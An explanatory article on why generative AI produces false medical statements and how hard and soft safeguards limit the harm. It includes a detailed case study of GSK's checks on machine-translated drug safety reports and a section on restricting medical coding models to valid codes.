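# Safeguards against false output from generative AI in healthcare

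## How generative models produce false medical statements, and where a safeguard can act

Health services now use generative AI to draft clinical notes, summarise records, translate reports, answer patients' questions and suggest treatment. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false, and a false statement in medicine can lead to a patient being given the wrong drug. Output that is stated as fact but is false, or not supported by the model's source, is usually called a hallucination.

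Developers try to train hallucination out of their models. A hospital or pharmacy that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it but can surround it with checks and restrictions, called safeguards or guardrails. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in things such as a model's input and output and decides whether and how to act on the risks in them. Whether a guardrail helps depends a good deal on how the false statement arose.

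### One token at a time

Suppose a model has to summarise a doctor's note that reads "Started hydroxyzine 25 mg for itching". Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. The model has written "The patient now takes hydr", and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose "oxyzine" gets 93%, "alazine" gets 5%, and all other tokens share the rest. (These figures are made up, and a real model may split the words differently.) The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. About one draft in twenty will therefore state that the patient takes hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong sentence reads as well as the right one, and the procedure has no step that looks up the finished claim.

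*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, or in logarithms:

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here D is the probability that the model assigns and tᵢ is the i-th token. A high value means that the text resembles the model's training text. True sentences often do, but so do many false ones. The paper shows that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, and notes that any model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes produce a false one. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the document. If a summary has 200 places where a wrong token would change the medical content, and the model gets each right 99.9% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error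 is about 18%.

Developers can lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At the lowest setting, the software always picks the most likely token, which would prevent the hydralazine error. This does not help when the wrong token is the most likely one, as may happen with a rare disease or a guideline that changed after training.

In those cases the model is in effect guessing, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing encourage it. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty. Even tests designed to expose hallucination can have this flaw. Med-HALT, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*,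 gives one point for a right answer and takes off a quarter point for a wrong one. If a blank scored zero, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. A blind pick among four options has p = 0.25, so it would still score better on average than a blank.

### Invention, distortion and omission

Kim and colleagues collected examples of three distinct kinds of error: invention, distortion and omission. Invention adds something the source does not contain. When a speaker described falling ill with a virus, transcription software added that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that does not exist. Distortion changes what the source contains. One note recorded that a patient denied edema, which is fluid swelling in any part of the body, but the summary said she denied leg swelling. Omission leaves out something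 that belongs in the output. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a timeline of a patient's illness that left out a gastric bypass operation from six years earlier, although one reviewing physician called the operation crucial to the diagnosis.

Fabrications, distortions and omissions need different checks. Software can find an invented drug name in the text itself. To catch a distortion, it has to compare the sentence with its source. An omission leaves nothing in the output to inspect, so the check has to start from the source and somehow establish which parts of it mattered.

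Experts disagree about how to classify these errors and how risky they are. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked up the same model outputs for Kim and colleagues. On an index where 1 means full agreement, their agreement was 0.272 on the type of error and 0.347 on its risk. For the gastric bypass case, one annotator flagged the missing operation, another the timing of two earlier visits, and another some findings placed at the wrong point in the timeline. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* sorts medical hallucination into seven categories, one of which combines neglect, distortion and fabrication of supplied context. Combining them hides the role of omissions, which seem to account for most of the severe harm.

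### How common the errors are

There is no single hallucination rate for medicine, so each figure below applies only to the test that produced it. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, found 21 relevant sources, only five of them empirical, and did not pool their numbers because the definitions, models and measures differed too much.

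In the current version of their paper, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with specialised medical training. The newer models include Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro and its medical model MedGemma. The first version, from March 2025, compared general-purpose models (OpenAI's o3-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1) with medical models (PMC-LLaMA, AlpaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B).

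The medical models in that first version were small and built on early versions of Meta's Llama, so their age or size, rather than their medical training, could explain their worse results. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives a similar caution about its own results. Most medical models did no better than several general ones, but the systems differed in generation, scale and overall capability, so the result can't show that medical fine-tuning fails. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, often came second in that benchmark.

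In a study by Kim and colleagues, physicians also read the output of five models on 20 published hospital cases. GPT-4o hallucinated in 24.6% of its timelines and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.5%. Both models date from 2024, and these numbers are now out of date. Later models still hallucinate on harder material. On the complex clinical tasks in *MHB*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, the best performer, Claude 4 Sonnet, hallucinated in 29.1% of cases, and some open models in more than 57%.

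The survey that accompanies the Kim paper drew 75 people in late 2024, 70 of whom completed it. Medical researchers were the largest group, at 29, and only 23 respondents were physicians, though people often describe the whole group as clinicians. Thirty-seven reported encountering hallucinations, most often in literature reviews, and 51 said they cross-checked output against other sources. Seven rated the impact of hallucinations high or very high, while 52 rated it moderate or lower. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how often errors occur, but the habit of checking may explain why most respondents weren't very alarmed.

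A hallucination count treats a wrong date and a wrong dose alike. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, latest version July 2026) measures potential harm instead. It uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024, whose details were altered so that nobody could recognise the patients. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice, making 1,100 tasks in total. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions for these cases from 1 to 9. An answer should recommend any action rated 7 or higher, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

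One study tested 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools, which fetch medical documents for a model to base its answer on. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and LiSA, a clinical tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained advice that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it unchanged. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing for the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model.

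Generative models still give wrong advice. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose with preventive medication and at a slower infusion rate.

With a more lenient grader, I expect the share of omissions would be somewhat below 80%, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect from a consultation note. The raters came mostly from academic hospitals, and *First, do NOHARM* warns against reading its figures as rates of events in real clinics.

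However, *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark with a preregistered analysis plan, found a result in the same direction. It scored six models separately for harm by omission and by commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, Anthropic's Opus 0.79 and 0.16, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 2.28 and 0.60. Opus also did the grading, so its own good score is somewhat suspect.

The clinical tools in *First, do NOHARM* beat the general models. These tools retrieve documents, whereas Kim's medical models had extra medical training, so the two studies' seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable. AMBOSS, the vendor of LiSA, reports in its own newsroom that LiSA came first, with 86.15% on the benchmark's main score. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to patients' own questions unsafe.

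### Where a system can be restricted

A deployed model is one part of a larger product, and the builder controls the other parts. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), written for products that fall outside medical device approval, recommends safeguards at several layers so that a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses. The table below regroups these safeguards by what the builder restricts, with a separate row for actions.

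| Point | Possible restriction | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| What enters | Block unsuitable questions; drop retrieved documents that barely match the query | An error in a document that does match |
| What the model may write | Accept only fixed fields or values from a closed list | The wrong value from the list |
| What software checks afterwards | Look up each drug name; compare each sentence with its source | Any error that the check does not cover |
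| What action may follow | Let the system draft an order but not send it; pass doubtful cases to a person | An error that the person misses |
| What the user sees | Show sources, their dates, and a label marking AI text | An error behind a link that nobody opens |

When a check fails, the product can show a safe standard message, have the model try again, or hand the case to a human expert, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Handing the case over is a form of abstention, since the system declines to give an output. It is often the safest choice, but a system that abstains on half its cases leaves half the work undone. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the system's coverage, which is the share of cases in which it gives an output.

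Two rows of the table rely on a person at the final step. People can accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it (automation bias), but they can also reject a right one. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases, two of them with access to GPT-5.4. The assistant raised their scores, but they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Had they included everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the assistant.

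### Hard and soft checks

A hard check gives a yes or no answer based on a fixed rule, such as whether a name is on a list or a dose is below a maximum. A soft check, often done by a second language model, gives a score or a warning that the output may be wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute makes nearly the same distinction between rules-based guardrails, which are fast, cheap and transparent but inflexible, and guardrails that use a language model, which are more flexible but cost more and slow the product down. It also describes a hybrid that applies rules first and uses the model only for difficult cases.

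A hard check that works as designed enforces its rule on every output. If the software rejects any drug name not on the list, no such name reaches the user, whatever the model generates. This suits errors that an institution has declared wholly preventable and unacceptable (never events), provided that someone can write a rule to catch them, which nobody has done for errors such as a summary leaving out something important.

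A soft check can try to answer that question, but without the guarantee. Dong and colleagues note that the reliability of Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to sort text into safe and unsafe categories, depends on how well it has learned the categories and how accurately it predicts them. Language models can also disagree sharply when used as judges. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between models on absolute scores was about 0.042, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

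By contrast, the automatic grader in *First, do NOHARM*, which is also a language model, agreed with physicians at 0.804 on a comparable scale, about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.784). This is probably because the grader had an answer key, the list of rated actions for each case, and only had to match the text against it. A soft check in daily use rarely has such a key. Using a different model to check the text does seem to help. In the same study, review by another model improved results by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did.

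Soft checks can also produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false sentences but also flags 5% of true ones (these figures are again invented). In 1,000 sentences of which 20 are false, it would catch 18 errors, miss two, and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and a tired reader may soon stop looking at them. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

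### Valid, faithful and correct

A hard check on drug names needs a list, usually a drug vocabulary, which is a maintained set of drug names and their identifiers. In the United States this is RxNorm, which the National Library of Medicine publishes and updates. RxNorm contains ingredients, such as hydroxyzine, brand names, and complete products that combine an ingredient with a strength and a form, such as a 25 mg oral tablet of hydroxyzine hydrochloride. Each concept has its own number, so software can recognise that two spellings or brand names refer to the same thing. A formulary is narrower and lists only the drugs that a particular programme or institution permits.

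Suppose the summary of the note about itching reads "hydralazine 25 mg". The software looks up hydralazine and finds it, and the strength also passes a check because the drug comes in 25 mg tablets. The output is valid, meaning that it uses only listed terms. But it is not faithful, because the note names hydroxyzine, and it is not correct, meaning true and right for the patient, because someone with an itch would get a drug that lowers blood pressure.

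If a doctor prescribed amoxicillin to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, a summary that copies the prescription is valid and faithful, but the prescription is dangerous. A model that silently replaced amoxicillin with a suitable antibiotic might produce the correct treatment, but the record would be unfaithful and the doctor would never learn of the mistake. A vocabulary check stops a made-up drug name like "Penmerol", an example from Kim and colleagues, but checking faithfulness requires the source, and checking correctness may require the patient's whole history and a clinician's judgement.

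The list can also cause errors. A newly approved drug may be missing, and the software then rejects a true statement. Some developers accept near matches to allow for misspellings, but a loose enough rule could replace one drug with another that has a similar name, such as hydroxyzine with hydralazine. A pharmacy's own catalogue can support further rules. The system in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* uses such a catalogue to stop some suggestions based on the verb, route or dose form in a dosing instruction.

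### What a test without failures proves

Someone has to measure whatever a hard check does not guarantee. If a team tests a system on n independent cases and sees no failures, the true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest p that would give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

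If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 3% after 100 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million prescriptions a year would make 1,000 errors a year.

Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate only if the tasks are independent. The 1,100 tasks in *First, do NOHARM* come from 100 cases with 11 versions each, and results within a case are correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85. By the standard correction for clustered data, these tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. If a system had no failures on any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, rather than the 0.27% given by 3/1,100. The bound also holds only for cases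 like those in the test, so a test without failures on typed English notes gives no bound for dictated notes or notes in another language.

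## GSK: checking drug names in machine-translated safety reports

Drug companies must collect reports of suspected side effects wherever they sell a product, so a safety team that works in English receives many reports in other languages. Hakim and colleagues, who included staff from the drug company GSK and outside researchers, trained a language model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. They added three safeguards: a filter for unsuitable documents, a check on drug and side-effect names, and highlighting for words that the model produced with low certainty. They posted a preprint in 2024, and *Scientific Reports* published the paper in July 2025.

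GlaxoSmithKline Biologicals, a GSK company, paid for the study and the writing of the paper. The GSK authors are salaried employees, and some own company shares. GSK safety staff did much of the assessment, with help from students at the University of North Carolina. The data are not public, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. The paper does report several results unfavorable to the system.

### From a Japanese report to an English narrative

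Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm after they go on sale. Its basic document is the individual case safety report, which describes one patient, the drugs they took, and what happened afterwards. Anything that goes wrong is called an "adverse event", whether or not a drug caused it. In one of the GSK reports, a patient regurgitated about half a dose of the oral rotavirus vaccine Rotarix a minute after receiving it, then got a replacement dose.

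Such a report has structured fields for things like dates and doses, as well as free text. The GSK model received both and wrote a single English narrative, so the task was partly translation and partly summary.

The team compared three models that could run on GSK's own servers: mT5-XL, MPT-7B and a Japanese version of StableLM. None could do the task without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The fine-tuning data included 131,037 GSK reports, of which 58,855 were in Japanese and the rest in German, French and Spanish. The team then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A perfect score is 1. mT5-XL reached 1.43, compared with 113 and 131 for the other two, probably because its original training data included a lot of Japanese.

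mT5-XL also did well on BLEU, a standard score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Its 0.39 usually indicates fairly high quality. But when drug safety experts read 210 of its narratives, they judged only 73 (35%) to be clinically accurate.

According to the preprint's text, 59% of the narratives had errors in drug names and 66% had errors in adverse events. Its table has 60% and 71% for the nearest categories. The gap is larger for clarity, where 45% of narratives got top marks according to the text and 15% according to the table. I would not rely on any single percentage here, but in both sets of figures most narratives contained a drug error and most contained an adverse event error. All of these rates describe the model's output before the checks. A current model would very probably translate better, since mT5 dates from 2020.

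An earlier pilot gave much better results. An expert found 16 of 20 translations acceptable overall and only two with wrong drug information. If the true rate of drug errors had been 60%, the chance of seeing two or fewer in 20 would have been about 1 in 200,000, so the pilot must have differed in its cases, reviewers or standards. A hospital or company that had stopped testing after the pilot would have badly misjudged the system.

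The human translations used for training had problems too. Reviewers compared 210 of them with the Japanese originals and found only 29 with nothing missing or added. A model trained on such pairs learns that the English need not match the Japanese, which may explain some of the content it made up.

### Never events

The team wanted to rule out certain mistakes altogether and called them "never events", a term from hospital safety. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines a never event as an incident that is wholly preventable because strong barriers against it are available nationally and every provider should have put them in place. A strong barrier reliably stops the harm. For example, a connector between a syringe and a line can be shaped so that nobody can give the medicine by the wrong route.

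Drug names made up by the model are a natural candidate for checking. Safety teams look for pairs of drug and adverse event that are reported more often than expected, and for a rare reaction a handful of reports can be enough to start an investigation. A report with the wrong drug name weakens the evidence against the correct drug and may implicate one that wasn't involved. The error also looks preventable, because drug names come from finite lists that software can search.

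Hakim and colleagues give another reason to remove false drug names before a person reads the text. A reviewer who corrects a false name may still remember it later as true.

In hospitals, however, never events happen regularly. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* lists a provisional 403 in England between April 2025 and March 2026, more than one a day. They include 166 operations or injections at the wrong site or on the wrong patient, 121 objects left inside patients, and 17 medicines given by the wrong route. A 2023/24 review found that some events on the official list did not belong there because the barriers against them were too weak.

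Of the 854 people and organisations that answered the 2024 consultation, 8% thought the framework effective and 66% thought it unfit for purpose. One complaint was that the term "never event" encourages blame. NHS England is exploring a replacement that would not require an event to be wholly preventable, and the old framework stays in force meanwhile. For software, preventing an error depends on how good the barrier is, because declaring the error a never event does nothing by itself.

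### The document filter

The filter acts before the model writes anything. It is meant to keep out documents that are not safety reports, which the model would otherwise turn into text that reads like a safety report.

The software first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. It then measures the distance from the new document to every report in the training data and keeps the smallest:

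score(x) = minᵣ distance(e(x), e(r))

Here x is the new document, r runs over the training reports, and e( ) is the embedding. A high score means no training report is similar to the new document, and the system can set the document aside.

The team tested the filter on genuine reports held back from training and on unrelated Japanese documents. They report an AUROC of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen unrelated document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine report 80% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.50 and a perfect filter 1.

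The paper also states that the unrelated documents could be told apart from the reports with three exceptions. If this means that all but three scored higher than every genuine report, the test must have been very small. With n unrelated documents, the AUROC would be at least (n − 3)/n, which is 0.80 or less only if n is at most 15. A test of this size can show that the idea works in principle, but not where a company should set the threshold or how many genuine reports it would lose.

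Companies are legally required to process genuine reports, so losing one would be a serious failure. Unusual reports, such as those about a new product, are presumably most at risk because they differ most from the training data. The filter should therefore send rejected documents to a person. A low score means only that the document resembles the training data, and most of the 210 narratives with errors came from ordinary reports.

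### The mismatch check

The second safeguard compares the names in the Japanese report with those in the English narrative. It is the only hard check of the three, and it works in four steps:

1. Search the Japanese text for every drug and adverse event on a list.
2. Search the English text in the same way.
3. Pair each term with its counterpart in the other language.
4. Flag any term that appears in only one of the two texts, and send the case for correction by software or a person.

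The model may have left out or garbled a term that appears only in the Japanese, and may have added one that appears only in the English.

The standard list of terms for adverse events is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of efgartigimod alfa* describes its five levels: lowest level terms, preferred terms, high level terms, high level group terms and system organ classes. For instance, "feeling queasy" is a lowest level term under the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to the gastrointestinal disorders. The levels matter when checking a translation because a translator may correctly write "nausea" for a more colloquial phrase, and software that compares only exact terms would raise a false alarm.

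Brand and generic drug names pose a similar problem, and mixing them up can be dangerous. Brilinta is a brand of ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, while Brintellix was a brand of the antidepressant vortioxetine. According to *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*, an article on drugs with names that look or sound alike, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 50 reports of confusion between the two in 21 months. Brintellix became Trintellix in the United States in 2016.

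Suppose Brilinta is the only drug named in a Japanese report. The table shows what the check would do with different English narratives, assuming that the list links each brand to its generic name. "Penmerol" is again an invented drug, and "Brilnita" is a misspelling.

| Drug names in the English narrative | Listed drug found in only one text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brilinta (ticagrelor) | None | Passes, rightly |
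| Brilinta (vortioxetine) | Vortioxetine, in the English | Flag |
| Brilinta, plus warfarin | Warfarin, in the English | Flag |
| Penmerol instead of Brilinta | Brilinta, in the Japanese | Flag |
| Brilinta, plus Penmerol | None | Passes, wrongly |
| Brilnita throughout | Brilinta, in the Japanese | Flag |
| Brilinta in one place, Brilnita in another | None | Passes, wrongly |

The paper documents the failure in the last row. The software doesn't recognise "Brilnita" as a drug, so it doesn't flag the word in the English. It also doesn't flag the drug as missing from the translation, because the correct spelling appears elsewhere and matches the drug in the Japanese.

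The check catches "Penmerol" when that name replaces a real one, and it catches a real drug that the model has added. By the same logic, though, it should miss an invented name that appears next to a full and correct set of real ones, because the invented name is not on its list. Closing this gap would require another component that recognises drug-like words whether or not they are listed, and that component would make mistakes of its own.

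The mismatch between Brilinta and vortioxetine can also go undetected if the patient was taking both drugs, because each name then appears in both texts. To catch this, the team added a separate rule that finds any drug name followed by another in parentheses and checks whether the dictionary lists them as a pair.

### How well the mismatch check worked

To test the check, the team used a program to pick 20 of the 210 cases at random. Human reviewers had already marked the drug errors in them, and the check flagged every drug name that the model had made up. Misspellings and mismatched brand and generic names counted as separate categories, and the check missed some of the misspellings for the reason given above. (The paper's discussion calls the 20 cases "carefully chosen", which sits awkwardly with random selection.)

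The strength of this result depends on how many invented names the 20 cases contained. If the check caught all k of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/k by the rule of three. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), is more accurate for small k and gives 45% for five names, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty.

About 60% of all the narratives had some kind of drug error, so 20 random ones would include about 12 with a drug error, and only some of those errors were invented names. Even 12 independent invented names would leave an upper bound of 22% on the miss rate, so the test can't rule out that the check misses one invented name in five. A fixed rule needs less testing than a statistical model for the cases it covers, because one can work out what it will do, but the test was meant to find out whether real invented names fall under the rule.

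The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. The best evidence comes from the team's run of the check on human translations, where ideally every listed term would have a counterpart in the other text. The "missrate", the share of listed terms in one text with no counterpart in the other, was high for adverse events in many cases.

Some of these alarms may have been justified, since many of the human translations had something missing or added. But the team suspects that others occurred because many adverse event terms are also everyday words. "Fall" is a MedDRA term, so a sentence saying that a patient's temperature began to fall could set off the check. Drug names are rarely everyday words, so the check is much more promising for drugs than for adverse events, although the model made more errors with adverse events.

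### Highlighting uncertain words

The third safeguard is a soft check. It colours the words about which the model was least certain, so that a reviewer knows where to look first. Uncertainty here means entropy, which the software calculates from the probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens:

Hᵢ = − Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Three tokens at 93%, 5% and 2% give 0.43 bits, and two tokens at 50% each give 1 bit. The formula uses only the model's probabilities, so the entropy is just as low when the model gives 99% to the wrong drug as when it gives 99% to the right one.

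The display has three shades, for the top 10%, 5% and 1% of tokens in the text by entropy. Because these cut-offs are relative, a 400-token narrative always gets about 40 coloured tokens, whether it is perfect or a third of its tokens are wrong. A reviewer therefore can't judge the quality of the text from the amount of colour.

To compare narratives, the team averaged the entropy of all the tokens in each one. Narratives that reviewers judged accurate had higher average entropy than those they judged inaccurate, which is the opposite of what you would expect. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0031). Narratives with fewer drug errors also tended to have higher entropy.

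The team tentatively suggests that the model was most confident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. Wording may also have contributed, because entropy rises whenever there are several good ways to phrase something, such as "developed a rash" and "experienced a rash", even if the facts are not in doubt. Repetition may have contributed too, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself gives the next word a very high probability. Reviewers did list repeated information among the errors, and this kind of repetition would lower the average entropy of bad narratives.

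A company that used the average to decide which narratives to review would have picked the wrong ones. The paper nevertheless calls entropy a useful, if subtle, signal. It may still help reviewers decide which words to check within a single narrative, but the evidence for that is one worked example, in which the team compared the coloured words with the errors a reviewer had found. Nobody measured whether the colours help reviewers catch more errors, and reviewers might read the uncoloured words less carefully.

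### Does it eliminate key errors?

The preprint's abstract refers to "eliminating the occurrence of key errors", including wrong pharmacovigilance terms. This claim is reasonable for a real drug name that is in the narrative but not in the source, provided that the list contains the name and somebody acts on the flag. It is not reasonable for most of the errors the reviewers found in the narratives. The percentages in this table come from the preprint's table of errors.

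| Error in the narrative | Share of 210 narratives | Can a comparison of names find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong adverse event, or wrong outcome | 71% | Sometimes |
| Wrong date or time | 64% | No |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 60% | Sometimes |
| Narrative contradicts itself | 41% | No |
| Wrong time from dose to reaction | 23% | No |
| Wrong dose | 16% | No |
| Error about stopping or restarting the drug | 6% | No |

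The case in the last row is rare but important. If a rash clears up when the patient stops a drug and comes back when the patient takes it again, that is some of the best evidence that the drug caused it. A translated narrative can have every drug name right and still get this backwards, turn "no nausea" into "nausea", or match two drugs to the wrong reactions.

The narrative can also give a real drug the wrong role. Safety reports distinguish the drug the reporter suspects from the others the patient was taking. If the source lists ticagrelor as the suspect drug and warfarin as a background medicine, and the narrative reverses them, the check still passes because both names appear in both texts.

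A drug's role in a report is hard to get right even without translation. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked pharmacy experts to identify the main suspect drugs in 50 reports from the FDA's database. In the 45 cases that the experts could assess, the role recorded in the database matched their judgment 78% of the time. Answers from versions of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 matched it 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, and pharmacy students' answers matched it 87% of the time.

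This suggests that a current model could serve as a soft check on roles, though the scoring was lenient. In 28 of the 45 cases, the experts had named more than one suspect, and picking any of them counted as correct. Jung and colleagues report that the best models did significantly better than the database (p = 0.037), but they ran each model five times on the same 45 cases and seem to have treated the 225 answers as independent. With the correct sample size, the difference could well be due to chance.

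Hakim and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their hard check deals mainly with invented drug names. They count mistakes about adverse events and about stopping or restarting a drug as further never events, which they have yet to address. They didn't solve the misspelling problem, but suggest catching errors when a report first comes in or using the structured fields instead of the free text. Using the structured fields seems better to me, because dates, doses and roles often have their own fields, which software could also compare with the narrative.

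### Later work

GSK staff have also used language models to search journals for adverse events. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues describe using custom prompts to reduce the work involved. This task involves finding relevant articles rather than translating reports, so it doesn't test the translation safeguards.

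Invented drug names remain a problem in the field. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026 and found such names reported across several kinds of task. They describe the GSK paper as a position paper, although it also includes tests. Those tests share the weakness that the review found most often, which is in evaluation design. One rater judged the design to be at high risk of bias in 58 of the 83 studies, and the other in 63.

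The closest thing to a larger trial of the general approach is from outside drug safety. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five rule-based checks around models that give clinical advice. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios based on patient encounters at three hospital sites. When the system could withhold doubtful answers and refer them to a clinician, none of the answers that reached the user broke a rule.

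An emergency physician then read 30 of the answers that had passed, without knowing that they had passed. The physician rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. With one reader and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, including a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug, and a list of valid drug names would not have stopped them.

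## Medical codes and drug names: limiting the model to an approved list as it writes

The GSK mismatch check looks for wrong drug names after the model has written them. Software can also prevent the model from writing any name that is not on an approved list. Medical coding is a good test of this approach because every code comes from an official list and professional coders have already supplied answers to compare with.

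American hospitals give each diagnosis a code from ICD-10-CM, a list of more than 70,000 codes used for billing and statistics. The codes form a tree. J45 is asthma, J45.4 is moderate persistent asthma, and J45.41 is the same with an acute flare-up. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) explains that only the codes at the ends of the branches are valid for billing, and calls codes with the same parent "siblings". J45.40, for uncomplicated cases, is a sibling of J45.41. J45.43 looks as plausible as either but doesn't exist. An approved list rules out J45.43 but doesn't help anyone choose between J45.40 and J45.41.

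### GPT-4 as a medical coder

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave each model the official descriptions of codes from a year of records at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes, 45.9% of codes from the older ICD-9-CM and 49.8% of procedure codes. Llama 2 70B matched fewer than 3% of the codes on each list.

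The paper reports that 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers were invented codes, or about 12% of all its ICD-10-CM answers. If a hospital had rejected every code not on the list, about 34% of the answers would have been right, 12% would have been blank, and 54% would have been real codes that didn't match the description. In a sample weighted towards common codes, two physicians judged about a quarter of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers to be equivalent to the right code, or correct but too general.

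Newer models have since replaced these, and training has nearly solved the task they failed. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that training on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, where the model also has to work out what is wrong with the patient, exact matches reached 69% after further training.

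### Giving the model a list to search

A hospital that can't retrain its model can let it look up codes. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a 2025 follow-up with nine models and 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. The software then found ten similar descriptions among more than a million hospital records, and the model chose from those. All the models did better with this step, and in many cases reviewers preferred their codes to the physicians'. The test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home, which is probably the easiest part of coding.

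*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Models had nine tools for searching the official coding materials, and the software blocked invented codes by rejecting any code that no search had returned. Even so, only 56% of the codes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 submitted matched those of the professional coders, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for the weakest models. The coders also made mistakes, so the models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

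The models had looked up most of their wrong codes (74% to 95%, depending on the model) in the official list before submitting them. The search tools still helped, mainly with rare codes. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of submitted codes that are right with the share of right codes found. With the tools, Opus's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on rare codes and from 0.50 to 0.58 on common ones. Yock and colleagues removed all the tools at once for this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusing unlisted codes.

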